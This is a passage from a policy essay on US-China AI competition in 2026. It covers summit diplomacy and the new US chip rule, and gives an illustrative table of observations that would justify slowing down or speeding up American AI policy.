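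Competition continued throughout. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same meeting (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)), and the new American chip rule took effect that day. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought the United States had gained little from three summits in a year. A former Chinese official said China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step instead of all at once. If so, negotiators should design any agreement on AI as a series of small exchanges that either side can stop if the other does. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

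### What should make Washington change course?

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to update the odds of each world by watching how fast the frontier moves, how quickly rivals copy new abilities and how much China invests. The table turns this into rules an official could apply, though the thresholds are only illustrative.

| Observation | Change in policy |
|---|---|
| Chinese models fall more than 12 months behind on several kinds of test | Use some of the extra time for longer safety pauses |
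| They stay within three months | Rely less on secrecy and more on defences and adoption |
| AI research goes from twice its old pace to four times | Lengthen waiting periods, tighten security, seek urgent talks |
| The best models, including unreleased ones, stop improving for a year | Move money from large training runs to adoption and new methods |
| China pools its scarce chips in one secret project | Prepare to speed up, and ask China to explain the project |
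| Inspectors find hidden training runs in realistic trials | Offer a verified slowdown |

The new chip rule will provide some of this evidence. If Moonshot's and Z.ai's next models are late and weak, an American slowdown would probably do less harm than its opponents fear. However, a delay would not show whether the chip rule or better defences against distillation had caused it.

Officials should not react to every release. Waiting for two releases and several independent tests would have avoided July's mistake about Kimi K3. But two releases can take a year, which is longer than the lead. If AI progress is compounding, the evidence may also arrive after the best time to act.

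Officials should therefore demand more evidence for policies that are harder to reverse. One worrying report from METR is enough to justify doubling a waiting period, because the government can shorten it again a month later. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model or starting a crash programme should require much stronger evidence.
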